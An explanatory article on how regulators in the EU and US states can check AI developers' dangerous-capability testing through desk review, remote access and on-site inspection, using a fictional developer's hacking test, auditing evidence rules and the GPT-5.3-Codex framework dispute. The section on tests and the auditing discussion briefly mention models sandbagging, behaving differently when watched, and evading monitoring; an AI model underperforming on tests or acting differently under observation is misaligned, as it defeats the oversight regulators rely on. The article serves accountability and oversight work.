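# Desk review and on-site inspection of AI developers' safety testing

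## What desk review and on-site inspection are

Desk review and on-site inspection are two ways for a regulator to check whether a company has done what the law requires. In a desk review, officials judge compliance from documents the company wrote, without seeing the records behind them. In an on-site inspection, officials go to the company's premises, where they examine records, question staff or watch work in progress. Remote inspection falls between the two, with officials examining records or systems from elsewhere through access the company must grant. Regulators of banks, medicines and nuclear plants have long used both desk reviews and on-site inspections.

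Regulators of artificial intelligence now face the same choice. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most capable AI models to write down how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they found. These documents largely describe tests that the developers' own staff designed, ran and scored. A regulator who receives one has to decide how far to rely on it.

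### The tests and the documents about them

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm, or could do it unaided. Testers can't safely try this on real targets such as a power grid, so they build tasks that stand in for the harm, such as breaking into a simulated network. They run the model on each task, often several times, score the attempts, and compare the total with a level the developer set beforehand. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers may give the model more computing time, better software tools, or extra training that stops it from refusing dangerous requests. Without elicitation, a low score is hard to interpret because the model may be capable of far more. Some models may also underperform on purpose when they detect a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

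The EU's rules on such tests are in its Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Zacherl (2025) reproduces the full text in *Code of Practice*. Developers who sign the Code commit to eliciting a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares that commitment with the practice of eight developers, including details such as flexible limits on text length in cyber tests and results over five attempts in weapons tests. Such choices can change a score considerably, so a reader needs to know them.

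A safety framework is the developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for, which results lead it to act, and how it acts. Under the Code, it must include the criteria for calling a risk acceptable, the safeguards for each tier of risk, the points in development that trigger lighter tests, and the people responsible. California's statute on frontier models, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, has a comparable list. Large developers there must also explain how they use outside assessors, protect unreleased models from theft, and manage risks from using their own models internally. They must publish the framework, follow it, and review it every year.

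A threshold in a framework may be written in words rather than numbers. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, offers a template framework whose wording developers can adapt. Its sample of an unacceptable cyber risk is a model that can carry out attacks on its own with the sophistication and scale typical of nation states, at a cost comparable to or below that of human experts. To apply such a threshold, a regulator has to know which test scores the developer would treat as reaching it.

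A model report covers one model. The developer writes it for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and normally delivers it by the time the model goes on the market. According to the text in Zacherl, the developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how it ran the tests, scored them and elicited the model's capabilities. For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The developer also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The AI Office receives all of this unredacted unless national security law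 requires redactions, while the public gets at most a summary.

A transparency report is a public document that US state laws require when a developer deploys a covered model. Developers often issue it as a "system card", which the California statute allows. In Public.Law's text, the basic contents are the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of third parties. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years and, where possible, describe and justify each redaction. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

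### Three questions about one test report

A fictional developer, Northfield, tests a new model for its ability to break into computer networks. Northfield's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 20% of a set of 40 hacking tasks. In its report, Northfield states that the model, running without its usual refusals, solved 6 of the 40 tasks. That is 15%, so Northfield releases the model without the extra safeguards.

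An official can check whether the report contains what the law requires by comparing it with the legal text. If Northfield signed the Code and never explained what counted as solving a task, the report has a deficiency that the official can establish from desk review alone. Some items take expert judgement, such as whether a justification is "detailed" enough, but the official is still judging what is on the page.

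The official can learn little about whether the report is true from the report alone. They can confirm that 6 divided by 40 is 15%, but not that the model solved 6 tasks. Suppose Northfield's scoring program recorded 9 successes, and an engineer then overruled 3 of them because the model had exploited a flaw in the test environment instead of breaking in. The original scores would give a success rate of 22.5%, which is above the threshold. The engineer may well have been right, but to judge that, the official needs the raw test records: the transcripts of those 3 attempts, the original scores, and whatever reason the engineer noted at the time. To check Northfield's claim about refusals, the official needs either the settings of the run or access to the version of the model that Northfield tested.

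A report can also leave out relevant results. Suppose every sentence in Northfield's report is true and the engineer's decisions were sound, but two weeks earlier the same team had run the same 40 tasks with ten times the computing budget. The model solved 14 of them, or 35%, and Northfield did not mention that run. An official who traces the reported 15% back to its logs will find everything in order, because those logs belong to the run that Northfield chose to report. To find the other run, the official has to start from a source that covers all runs, whether or not anyone wrote them up, such as the company's job scheduling system, the computing bills, or the memory of someone on the team. The official then checks whether any of those runs are missing from the report.

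A developer may leave a run out of a summary for good reason, such as a software bug that made testers abandon it or the need to keep the summary short. Under the Code, the question would be whether the larger run was relevant to understanding the model's risks, which it plainly was in Northfield's case. In California, it would be whether the published account was materially misleading. Readers of public documents can seldom answer either question. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings.

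Answering all three questions would not show whether the 40 hacking tasks were a good measure of danger. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews, which establish whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which establish whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. In the EU the two overlap, because signatories of the Code commit to "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so a weak test can itself be a failure to comply.

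### Kinds of evidence and why auditors rank them

Financial auditors face the same problem because they too must assess a company from records it keeps. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of US-listed companies, sets out its evidence standard in *AS 1105*. Under this standard, an auditor treats financial statements as a set of assertions by management. Management asserts, among other things, that recorded transactions occurred and that the statements are complete, meaning they contain everything they should. Another assertion concerns presentation and disclosure. These three assertions resemble the questions of truth, omission and required content in the Northfield case. Auditors likewise choose a procedure to suit the assertion, and the standard describes seven procedures.

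| Procedure | What the auditor does | A counterpart in the Northfield case |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks knowledgeable people inside or outside the company | Ask the engineer why 3 successes became failures |
| Inspection | Examines records or physical assets | Read the transcripts and score files |
| Observation | Watches other people carry out a process | Watch the team run and score a task |
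| Confirmation | Obtains a written reply directly from another party | Ask the cloud provider how much computing time the team used |
| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Divide 6 by 40 |
| Re-performance | Independently repeats the company's procedure | Run the 40 tasks again |
| Analytical procedures | Looks for implausible relationships among data | Compare the score with those of earlier models |

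"Inspection" has a narrower meaning in this table than in "on-site inspection". For example, an auditor who reads a contract on a screen at home is inspecting it in the table's sense.

Auditors rank evidence by a few general rules about reliability; the standard does not rank the seven procedures themselves. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence that reaches them through others. Original documents are more reliable than copies or conversions. A company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it, such as limits on who can alter a file. Most of these rules reflect the principle that evidence proves less the more chances an interested party has had to select, reword or change it before it reaches the auditor.

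Under those rules, inquiry of the company's own staff ranks low, and the PCAOB does not let auditors rely on it alone to conclude that a control works. Northfield's engineer could honestly give a mistaken account of the 3 overruled successes. Observation is direct, but it covers only the time the auditor is watching, and people may work differently when watched. The AI model may also behave differently. Re-performance ranks high because the auditor produces the result first-hand.

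A highly ranked procedure is not right for every question, because auditors need evidence to be relevant as well as reliable. If an official re-ran the 40 tasks under the settings in Northfield's report, the model might again solve about 6. That would be excellent evidence that the reported score was true, but it would not reveal the run with the larger budget. Asking a junior member of the team might quickly reveal that run, even though the answer would be weak evidence of any particular score.

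Auditors need more evidence where the risk of misstatement is greater, but under the standard, more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for its poor quality. Ten more summaries from Northfield would not fix the weakness of relying on Northfield's own account. Before auditors use information that a company produced, they must test either its accuracy and completeness or the controls that protect them. If two sources disagree, as the scoring program and the report did about the 3 successes, auditors have to resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of their work.

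The auditing rules on specialists also suit AI safety testing. Companies employ experts to value things that accountants cannot, much as AI developers employ virologists and security researchers to build and judge tests. Auditors may use such an expert's work, but they must examine the data, assumptions and methods behind it. The more power the company has to influence the expert's judgement, the more persuasive the evidence must be. By that reasoning, a finding by Northfield's own hacking team would need more support than the same finding by a team whose pay and contract did not depend on Northfield.

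Outside confirmation carries over less well from financial auditing to AI testing. An auditor checking a cash balance can write to the bank, which keeps its own record of the account, but few outsiders hold independent records of an AI test. A cloud provider may know how much computing time a developer used but not what it was used for, and an outside evaluator knows only about the tests it ran or saw. Northfield therefore has the only records of much of what happened inside its testing team.

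### The range between desk and site

Homewood and colleagues sort the sources that an outside reviewer could use into four tiers. Structural sources, such as system cards, organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational sources give the reviewer a closer view of daily work and include staff interviews, meetings, and walkthroughs that follow a task from start to finish. Technical sources include evaluation results, system logs and the reviewer's own tests of the model. They judge that wider access allows firmer findings but brings more security risk and coordination work. They rate system cards as public, staff interviews as moderately confidential and system logs as highly confidential. They discuss voluntary review by private firms,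 but the same sources would also be useful to a regulator.

A regulator can move through this range gradually. It might start with Northfield's framework and report, then request further documents. Signatories of the Code must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and must keep track of their key decisions. According to the text in Zacherl, they may wait to compile some of this material until the AI Office asks for it, so part of the file can be much newer than the events it describes. Even the first step includes some raw material as well as summaries, since a model report comes with a few raw samples. The reader has to trust that the developer drew them at random.

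Remote inspection falls between desk review and on-site inspection. Officials could query the model from their own offices through an API, a software connection that lets outsiders send it tasks, or read test logs through a secure link. An on-site visit might last a day, while an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with nearly the same access as staff, may stay for months. Brundage and colleagues grade audits along a similar range, using four "AI Assurance Levels". The higher the level, the less auditors take on trust.

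Officials can gather in-depth evidence remotely, for example by interviewing an engineer by video, and a visit to a developer's headquarters may yield only the policies already on its website. Some evidence is available only on site, either because it arises there, as in casual conversations between a reviewer and employees, or because the developer's security rules forbid taking sensitive records out of the building.

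## What the law lets a regulator read, enter and ask

In the EU, the AI Office can demand documents about a model and access to the model itself. Since July 2026 it has also been able to enter premises, copy records and question staff. However, the EU created that power to supervise certain AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, rather than the models inside them. In California, New York and Illinois, officials mostly receive what developers publish, along with some confidential reports. Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from 2028, and the auditors will have a right to see more than state officials do.

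The table compares the powers in the AI laws themselves. "None described" means that the law firm DLA Piper's comparison of the three state laws, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), mentions no such power.

| | EU: AI models (Articles 91–92) | EU: certain AI systems (Article 75a) | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents received | Framework and model report, if the developer signed the Code | Serious-incident reports on high-risk systems | Published framework and transparency report; risk assessments; incident reports | The same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 |
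| Power to demand more | Documents and information | Documents and information, by simple request or binding decision | None described | The redacted audit report |
| Access to the model | Yes, including every level that staff have | Access to the AI system, with explanations | None described | None described |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes, at premises in the EU | None described | None described |
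| Questioning of staff | No | Yes, during an inspection | None described | None described |
| Who sees unredacted material | AI Office and experts it appoints | AI Office and experts it appoints | No right for officials described | The outside auditor; no express right for officials |

### The EU's sequence for models

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that puts it on the market, usually its developer. The AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

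The AI Office normally starts with documents. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it require a provider to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data, model reports and other compliance materials (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The power also covers developers that never signed the Code of Practice, the most prominent of which was Meta as of May 2026. The Commission warns those developers in its guidelines to expect more requests and to supply more detail.

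In the Northfield case, officials could ask for the transcripts of the 3 successes that the engineer overruled. They could also ask for a list of every run of the 40 hacking tasks, which should include the run with the larger budget. But Northfield would compile that list itself, and if it left the run off again, officials doing a desk review would have little to check the list against. Northfield would now risk a fine for an incomplete answer, however.

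As a next step, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page allows an evaluation to check compliance "where the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient". It also allows one to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

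Christoph presents document requests and evaluations as steps in an escalating sequence. That describes the compliance ground well, but the systemic-risk ground does not require documents to prove insufficient first. The words "in particular" also suggest that the AI Office need not wait for an alert. If officials had reason to think Northfield's model could break into real networks, they could request access to it without first making a series of document requests.

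The compliance ground depends largely on what "insufficient" means, which Article 92 does not define. A provider could argue that its documents already answer the question. The AI Office would have to give its reasons in any case, because it must state the legal basis, purpose and period for complying in any request for access. Asking for specific documents would help it explain those reasons. If officials ask for 3 transcripts and Northfield cannot produce them, the AI Office can cite the missing transcripts.

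Before requesting access, the AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. This is the closest the model rules come to an interview. However, Article 92 does not give officials the right to choose who speaks for the provider, so Northfield could send its lawyers instead of the engineer.

### What access to a model includes

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Under the regulation, access may cover the model's weights (the numbers that training produced and that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure that hosts the model,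 and the means to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's own staff have, and is not limited to those levels.

That last provision matters for dangerous-capability tests. Northfield's team tested a version of the model that lacks the usual refusals and that ordinary customers cannot use. If Northfield's staff can run that version, the AI Office can ask to run it too. Without that access, officials would be testing the refusals along with the capability.

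The Commission can also set minimum requirements for the speed and volume of access, and providers must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A slow connection, for example, could prevent officials from repeating Northfield's larger run. The Commission can have the provider stop logging what officials do where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. A developer that could read those logs would learn which tasks the officials used and could prepare its next model for them.

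All of this concerns access to the model, and the regulation does not mention records of past tests. It requires providers to open up "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs. On a natural reading of that phrase, a score file from last month is not an element of the model, even if every employee can open it, though a broader reading may be possible. On the narrower reading, officials would use Article 92 to run Northfield's 40 tasks again and Article 91 to obtain the original transcripts. They would need both to learn whether the model can do more than Northfield reported and whether Northfield already knew.

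Neither article lets officials enter a building or question an employee, and the implementing regulation adds no such power. A developer that refuses to let weights leave its premises might still invite officials in to evaluate the model there, but the visit would give them no right to search files or question staff.

### Refusals, fines and confidential files

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a provider that refuses a request for information or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaking the Act's substantive rules, giving incomplete or misleading answers under Article 91, and denying access under Article 92, so refusing access to hide a breach does not lower the maximum fine. Article 101 contains no lower tier for refused information or access, although Christoph gives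 a ceiling of 1%.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to be heard. The Commission can use its powers to gather information before opening formal proceedings. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, it can also keep a model off the market before proceedings begin.

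The time limits allow for slow investigations. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for documents or model access restarts the five-year period. The total is normally limited to ten years, plus any time spent in court. The Code's ten-year rule on keeping descriptions of evaluations should preserve some record of Northfield's test for most or all of that time, though not necessarily every transcript.

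Outside experts that the AI Office appoints to evaluate a model must keep sensitive information confidential. If the Commission moves towards a fine, the provider can see the evidence against it, which may include material from other companies, such as an outside evaluator's test results. Normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider see such documents in full, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents even from them. Third parties therefore have less reason to fear that a competitor's staff will read the evidence they hand over.

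### Entry and questioning under Article 75a

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, introduced the power to enter premises. It made the AI Office the sole supervisor of certain AI systems and gave it corresponding inspection powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text.

The Act distinguishes models from systems. Northfield's trained model is a general-purpose model, and the chatbot that people use, with its interface and filters, is an AI system. Article 75(1) gives the AI Office exclusive charge of systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. This rule would cover Northfield's chatbot but not a hospital's diagnostic tool that another company built on Northfield's model. It excludes several groups of systems that other authorities supervise,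 such as those related to products under EU safety legislation and some used in law enforcement, finance or the courts. Article 75(1) also covers systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

For systems in its charge, the AI Office can carry out "all necessary remote or on-site inspections". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page sets out what officials may do during one:

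- enter any business premises, land or property of the company located in the EU;
- examine books, data and other relevant material, whatever medium holds them;
- take copies or extracts;
- ask the company's staff or representatives for oral or written explanations, and record the answers;
- seal premises, books or records for as long as the inspection requires.

These powers would fill many of the gaps in the Northfield investigation. Officials could sit beside the engineer and ask why she overruled 3 successes. They could copy the score files before anyone changed them, and search the job scheduler for runs missing from Northfield's list. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in a draft from the member states to those in competition law, under which EU officials have long searched company offices for evidence of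 cartels.

The AI Office must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and inform the national authority beforehand. If national law requires a court's permission to enter, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask why officials suspect a breach. The judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. If someone obstructs the officials, national authorities must assist them, with the police if appropriate. The AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to submit to the inspection.

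The AI Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, but it can inspect a company before opening one. It can also order a company to keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance. Outside an inspection, it can ask for information through a "simple request", which the company may decline, or through a binding decision. A company that answers a simple request can still face a fine if the answer is incorrect or misleading.

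### Could an inspection reach the model's test records?

Northfield might keep its model's test records in the same office as the team that builds its chatbot. Whether officials inspecting the chatbot could read those records is open to interpretation. The following argument is inferred from the text of the Act and its amendments, and the Court of Justice of the EU, which reviews the AI Office's decisions, may read that text differently.

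The argument for access is that officials may examine material "relevant to the execution of their tasks", and a chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on its model. Suppose they are checking whether the chatbot has adequate safeguards against producing sexual images of real people without their consent. From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus prohibits systems that lack such safeguards. If Northfield tested those safeguards on the model before building the chatbot, the results would be directly relevant, and it would make little sense to exclude them because they were filed under the model's name.

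The hacking test is harder to bring within an inspection of the chatbot. Article 75a lets officials inspect to carry out tasks under its own section of the Act, which covers enforcement for AI systems. Articles 91 and 92 are in a separate section on models, which gives no power of entry. A recital (an explanatory statement at the start of a law) in the Digital Omnibus makes the same division, referring to the Commission's exclusive competence over models under Article 88 and then to the AI Office's competence over systems. Officials must also state the subject of the inspection and keep their questions to staff within it. An official who came to check how the chatbot labels synthetic images could therefore hardly devote the inspection to the 40 hacking tasks.

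Under another recital, the AI Office may not use a related general power to avoid the limits on its specified powers. That passage concerns the powers it shares with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, and does not directly settle whether officials may use a system inspection to learn about a model. But the same concern about circumvention would count against an inspection that named a chatbot as its subject when officials really wanted to check a model report.

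Officials who legitimately find model-test records during a system inspection seem free to use them. Article 75a restricts the use of information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which here means the whole AI Act, including its duties on models. If officials investigating the chatbot's safeguards found a file showing the run that solved 14 hacking tasks, they could apparently use it in a case about the model. They could at least follow it up with a precise request under Article 91. The most defensible reading is therefore that a system inspection may reach model-test records where they bear on a duty owed for that system, but that officials may not open a system inspection simply to audit the model's tests.

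Few of the duties the Act now places on AI systems would make a hacking test relevant. Its detailed rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for some products. The rules already in force include bans on certain practices and the transparency duties that Wilson Sonsini describes as new in August 2026. Dangerous-capability tests may become more relevant to system inspections once the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems apply.

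Officials can enter only premises in the EU, so they have no right to enter Northfield's testing offices if those are in San Francisco. It is less clear whether they can inspect records held outside the EU. Article 75a allows remote inspections and applies the words "located in the Union" only to premises and property, so officials at Northfield's Dublin office might be able to ask staff to open relevant files on a server in California. That too is an inference, and a company could contest it.

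### What American states receive

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and its publication duties apply to developers of frontier models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper finds these two laws and the Illinois act very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits. Large developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports, and they send state officials assessments of catastrophic risks and reports of critical safety incidents.

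Officials can check these documents against the statute and against each other, but DLA Piper describes no right to demand the test logs behind them. California requires developers to keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but this duty does not include sending them to the state. The ban on materially false or misleading statements would cover Northfield's 15% figure if omitting the larger run made it misleading, but the state would first have to find out about the run.

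New York gives the work to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department examines banks under separate legislation, and DLA Piper describes no equivalent power over AI developers. All three states can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for repeated ones.

State attorneys general can often subpoena documents and testimony under other laws when they investigate a suspected violation. They could obtain Northfield's transcripts this way, but only if someone first noticed that a published report might be wrong. A supervisor with the power to make routine inspections could look at a company without suspecting it of anything.

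An employee might be the one to notice a problem. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and Illinois copied those protections. DLA Piper says the RAISE Act lacks them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois act also creates confidential channels for staff to raise AI safety concerns. Northfield's engineer could use one to tell the state about the larger run. State officials would hear from her if she came forward, whereas an EU inspector acting within Article 75a could ask her directly.

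### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and its framework and annual audit requirements begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

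The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the signed law, describes the audit in detail. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Some on-site review is therefore likely, but a private auditor would carry it out under the developer's security rules.

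The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, which in the engrossed text also contains the duty to publish test results and the ban on misleading statements. An auditor at Northfield could ask whether the published 15% gave a fair picture, and would have grounds to request the run records. In the final report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain what information the auditor reviewed. How developers choose and pay their auditors affects how much weight that report deserves.

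Under the engrossed text, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and sends only the redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. If either asks for access to the report, the developer again provides it "with redactions". The developer keeps an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. DLA Piper likewise reads the enacted law as giving no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

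One provision in the engrossed text exempts from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general, along with any of the auditor's working papers that reach them. The drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes hold such documents, perhaps because a developer volunteered them or an investigator obtained them under another law. The provision does not oblige anyone to hand them over.

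Redactions could therefore hide the passage that officials need. Suppose Northfield's auditor wrote that the company had omitted a run in which the model solved 14 of 40 tasks. Northfield could remove the figure if that was necessary to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it would have to describe the redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allowed. Officials would have to judge that justification without seeing the figure.

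Developers also send Illinois confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, or within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials may be able to use these reports to decide where to look, but developers write these reports too.

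### Other audit proposals and the White House accord

Other American lawmakers have considered outside audits. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which large developers would hire private verification organisations that the government licenses and oversees. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar arrangement. In their 2025 versions, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate organisations to certify AI models, and its AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors.

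On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so it gives officials no legal right to read an auditor's findings, and a company that withheld them would be breaking its commitment but not the law.

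## Reading frameworks and model reports

Whatever powers a regulator has, its officials begin with the documents that a developer publishes or sends in. They can work through these in five steps, none of which requires contact with the developer:

1. Check that the documents contain what the law requires.
2. Compare what the developer reports doing with what its framework promises.
3. Compare the current documents with earlier versions.
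4. Test whether the reported numbers support the developer's conclusion.
5. List what is missing.

### Checking the required contents

Officials turn the legal text into a checklist and record the page where each item appears. For a model report under the EU's Code of Practice, the list would include the developer's justification for accepting the risks and the random samples of inputs and outputs. This is quick unless the report mentions an item without explaining it. For example, Northfield might address elicitation by writing only that it had used "standard elicitation techniques".

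*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a more detailed checklist that helps officials judge such cases. It sets a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, elicitation, results, the baseline for comparison, and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. To meet the standard, a developer must report details such as which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how many runs it made, and what findings would prove its conclusion wrong.

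In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three authors separately scored the reporting on most tests. All three then settled any disagreements and invited the developers to object. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but the reporting on any single test met far fewer. One o3 test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and another met 8 of 22. No test in the Claude report met more than 11, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5. None of the three developers gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions.

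These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so typical practice was probably worse. However, all three came out before STREAM, and later reports may be better. STREAM is also not law, so falling short of it is not necessarily a deficiency.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of a model's use. The average was just under 41, with xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14 and IBM highest at 95. Developers tended to disclose that they had tested for risks, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a model's test score came from memorized answers.

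Developers that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures effort. It also measures disclosure rather than accuracy, so Northfield could earn full marks for stating clearly that its model solved 6 of 40 tasks, even if that figure were wrong.

### Comparing the report with the framework

To compare a report with a framework, officials first need a list of what the developer promised. Homewood and colleagues describe several ways to make one. A reviewer can use the framework's text as it stands, translate it into controls and check whether each is in place, or translate it into processes and judge how mature each one is. Northfield's promise to add safeguards if a model solves 20% of the hacking tasks is easy to translate into a control because it has a trigger and an action. Its promise to "consider" a pause "as appropriate" is harder to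 translate, because Northfield could keep it without doing anything.

Many real promises are of the second kind. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to guide the grader. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 published frameworks in much more detail, using 65 weighted criteria that cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. It gives a score for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons, so a reader can check any of them.

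The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who could make or veto a final decision.

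An official should not read 18% as a rate of compliance, because no law requires all of the criteria. They draw on an earlier proposal, led by Siméon Campos, that adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Campos was also one of the graders. The graders scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they write down. Still, the vagueness they found limits what this step can achieve. If a framework promises little, an official who finds no breach of it will have learned little about safety.

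### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A dispute in February 2026 shows how much outsiders can establish with this comparison. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached that level (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. Such a release would also have violated California's SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their frameworks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

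The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table has columns for each capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI will apply. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column, however, describes models that could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

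OpenAI replied that it requires the misalignment safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

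The Midas Project's reading of the safeguards column is the more natural one on the text alone. At least one outside reader had understood the column the same way long before the dispute. The April 2025 LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the rule without any autonomy condition, though it included the word "probably". OpenAI's reading also has some support, because a safeguard responds to a risk, and the misalignment risk in the neighbouring column arises only together with autonomy.

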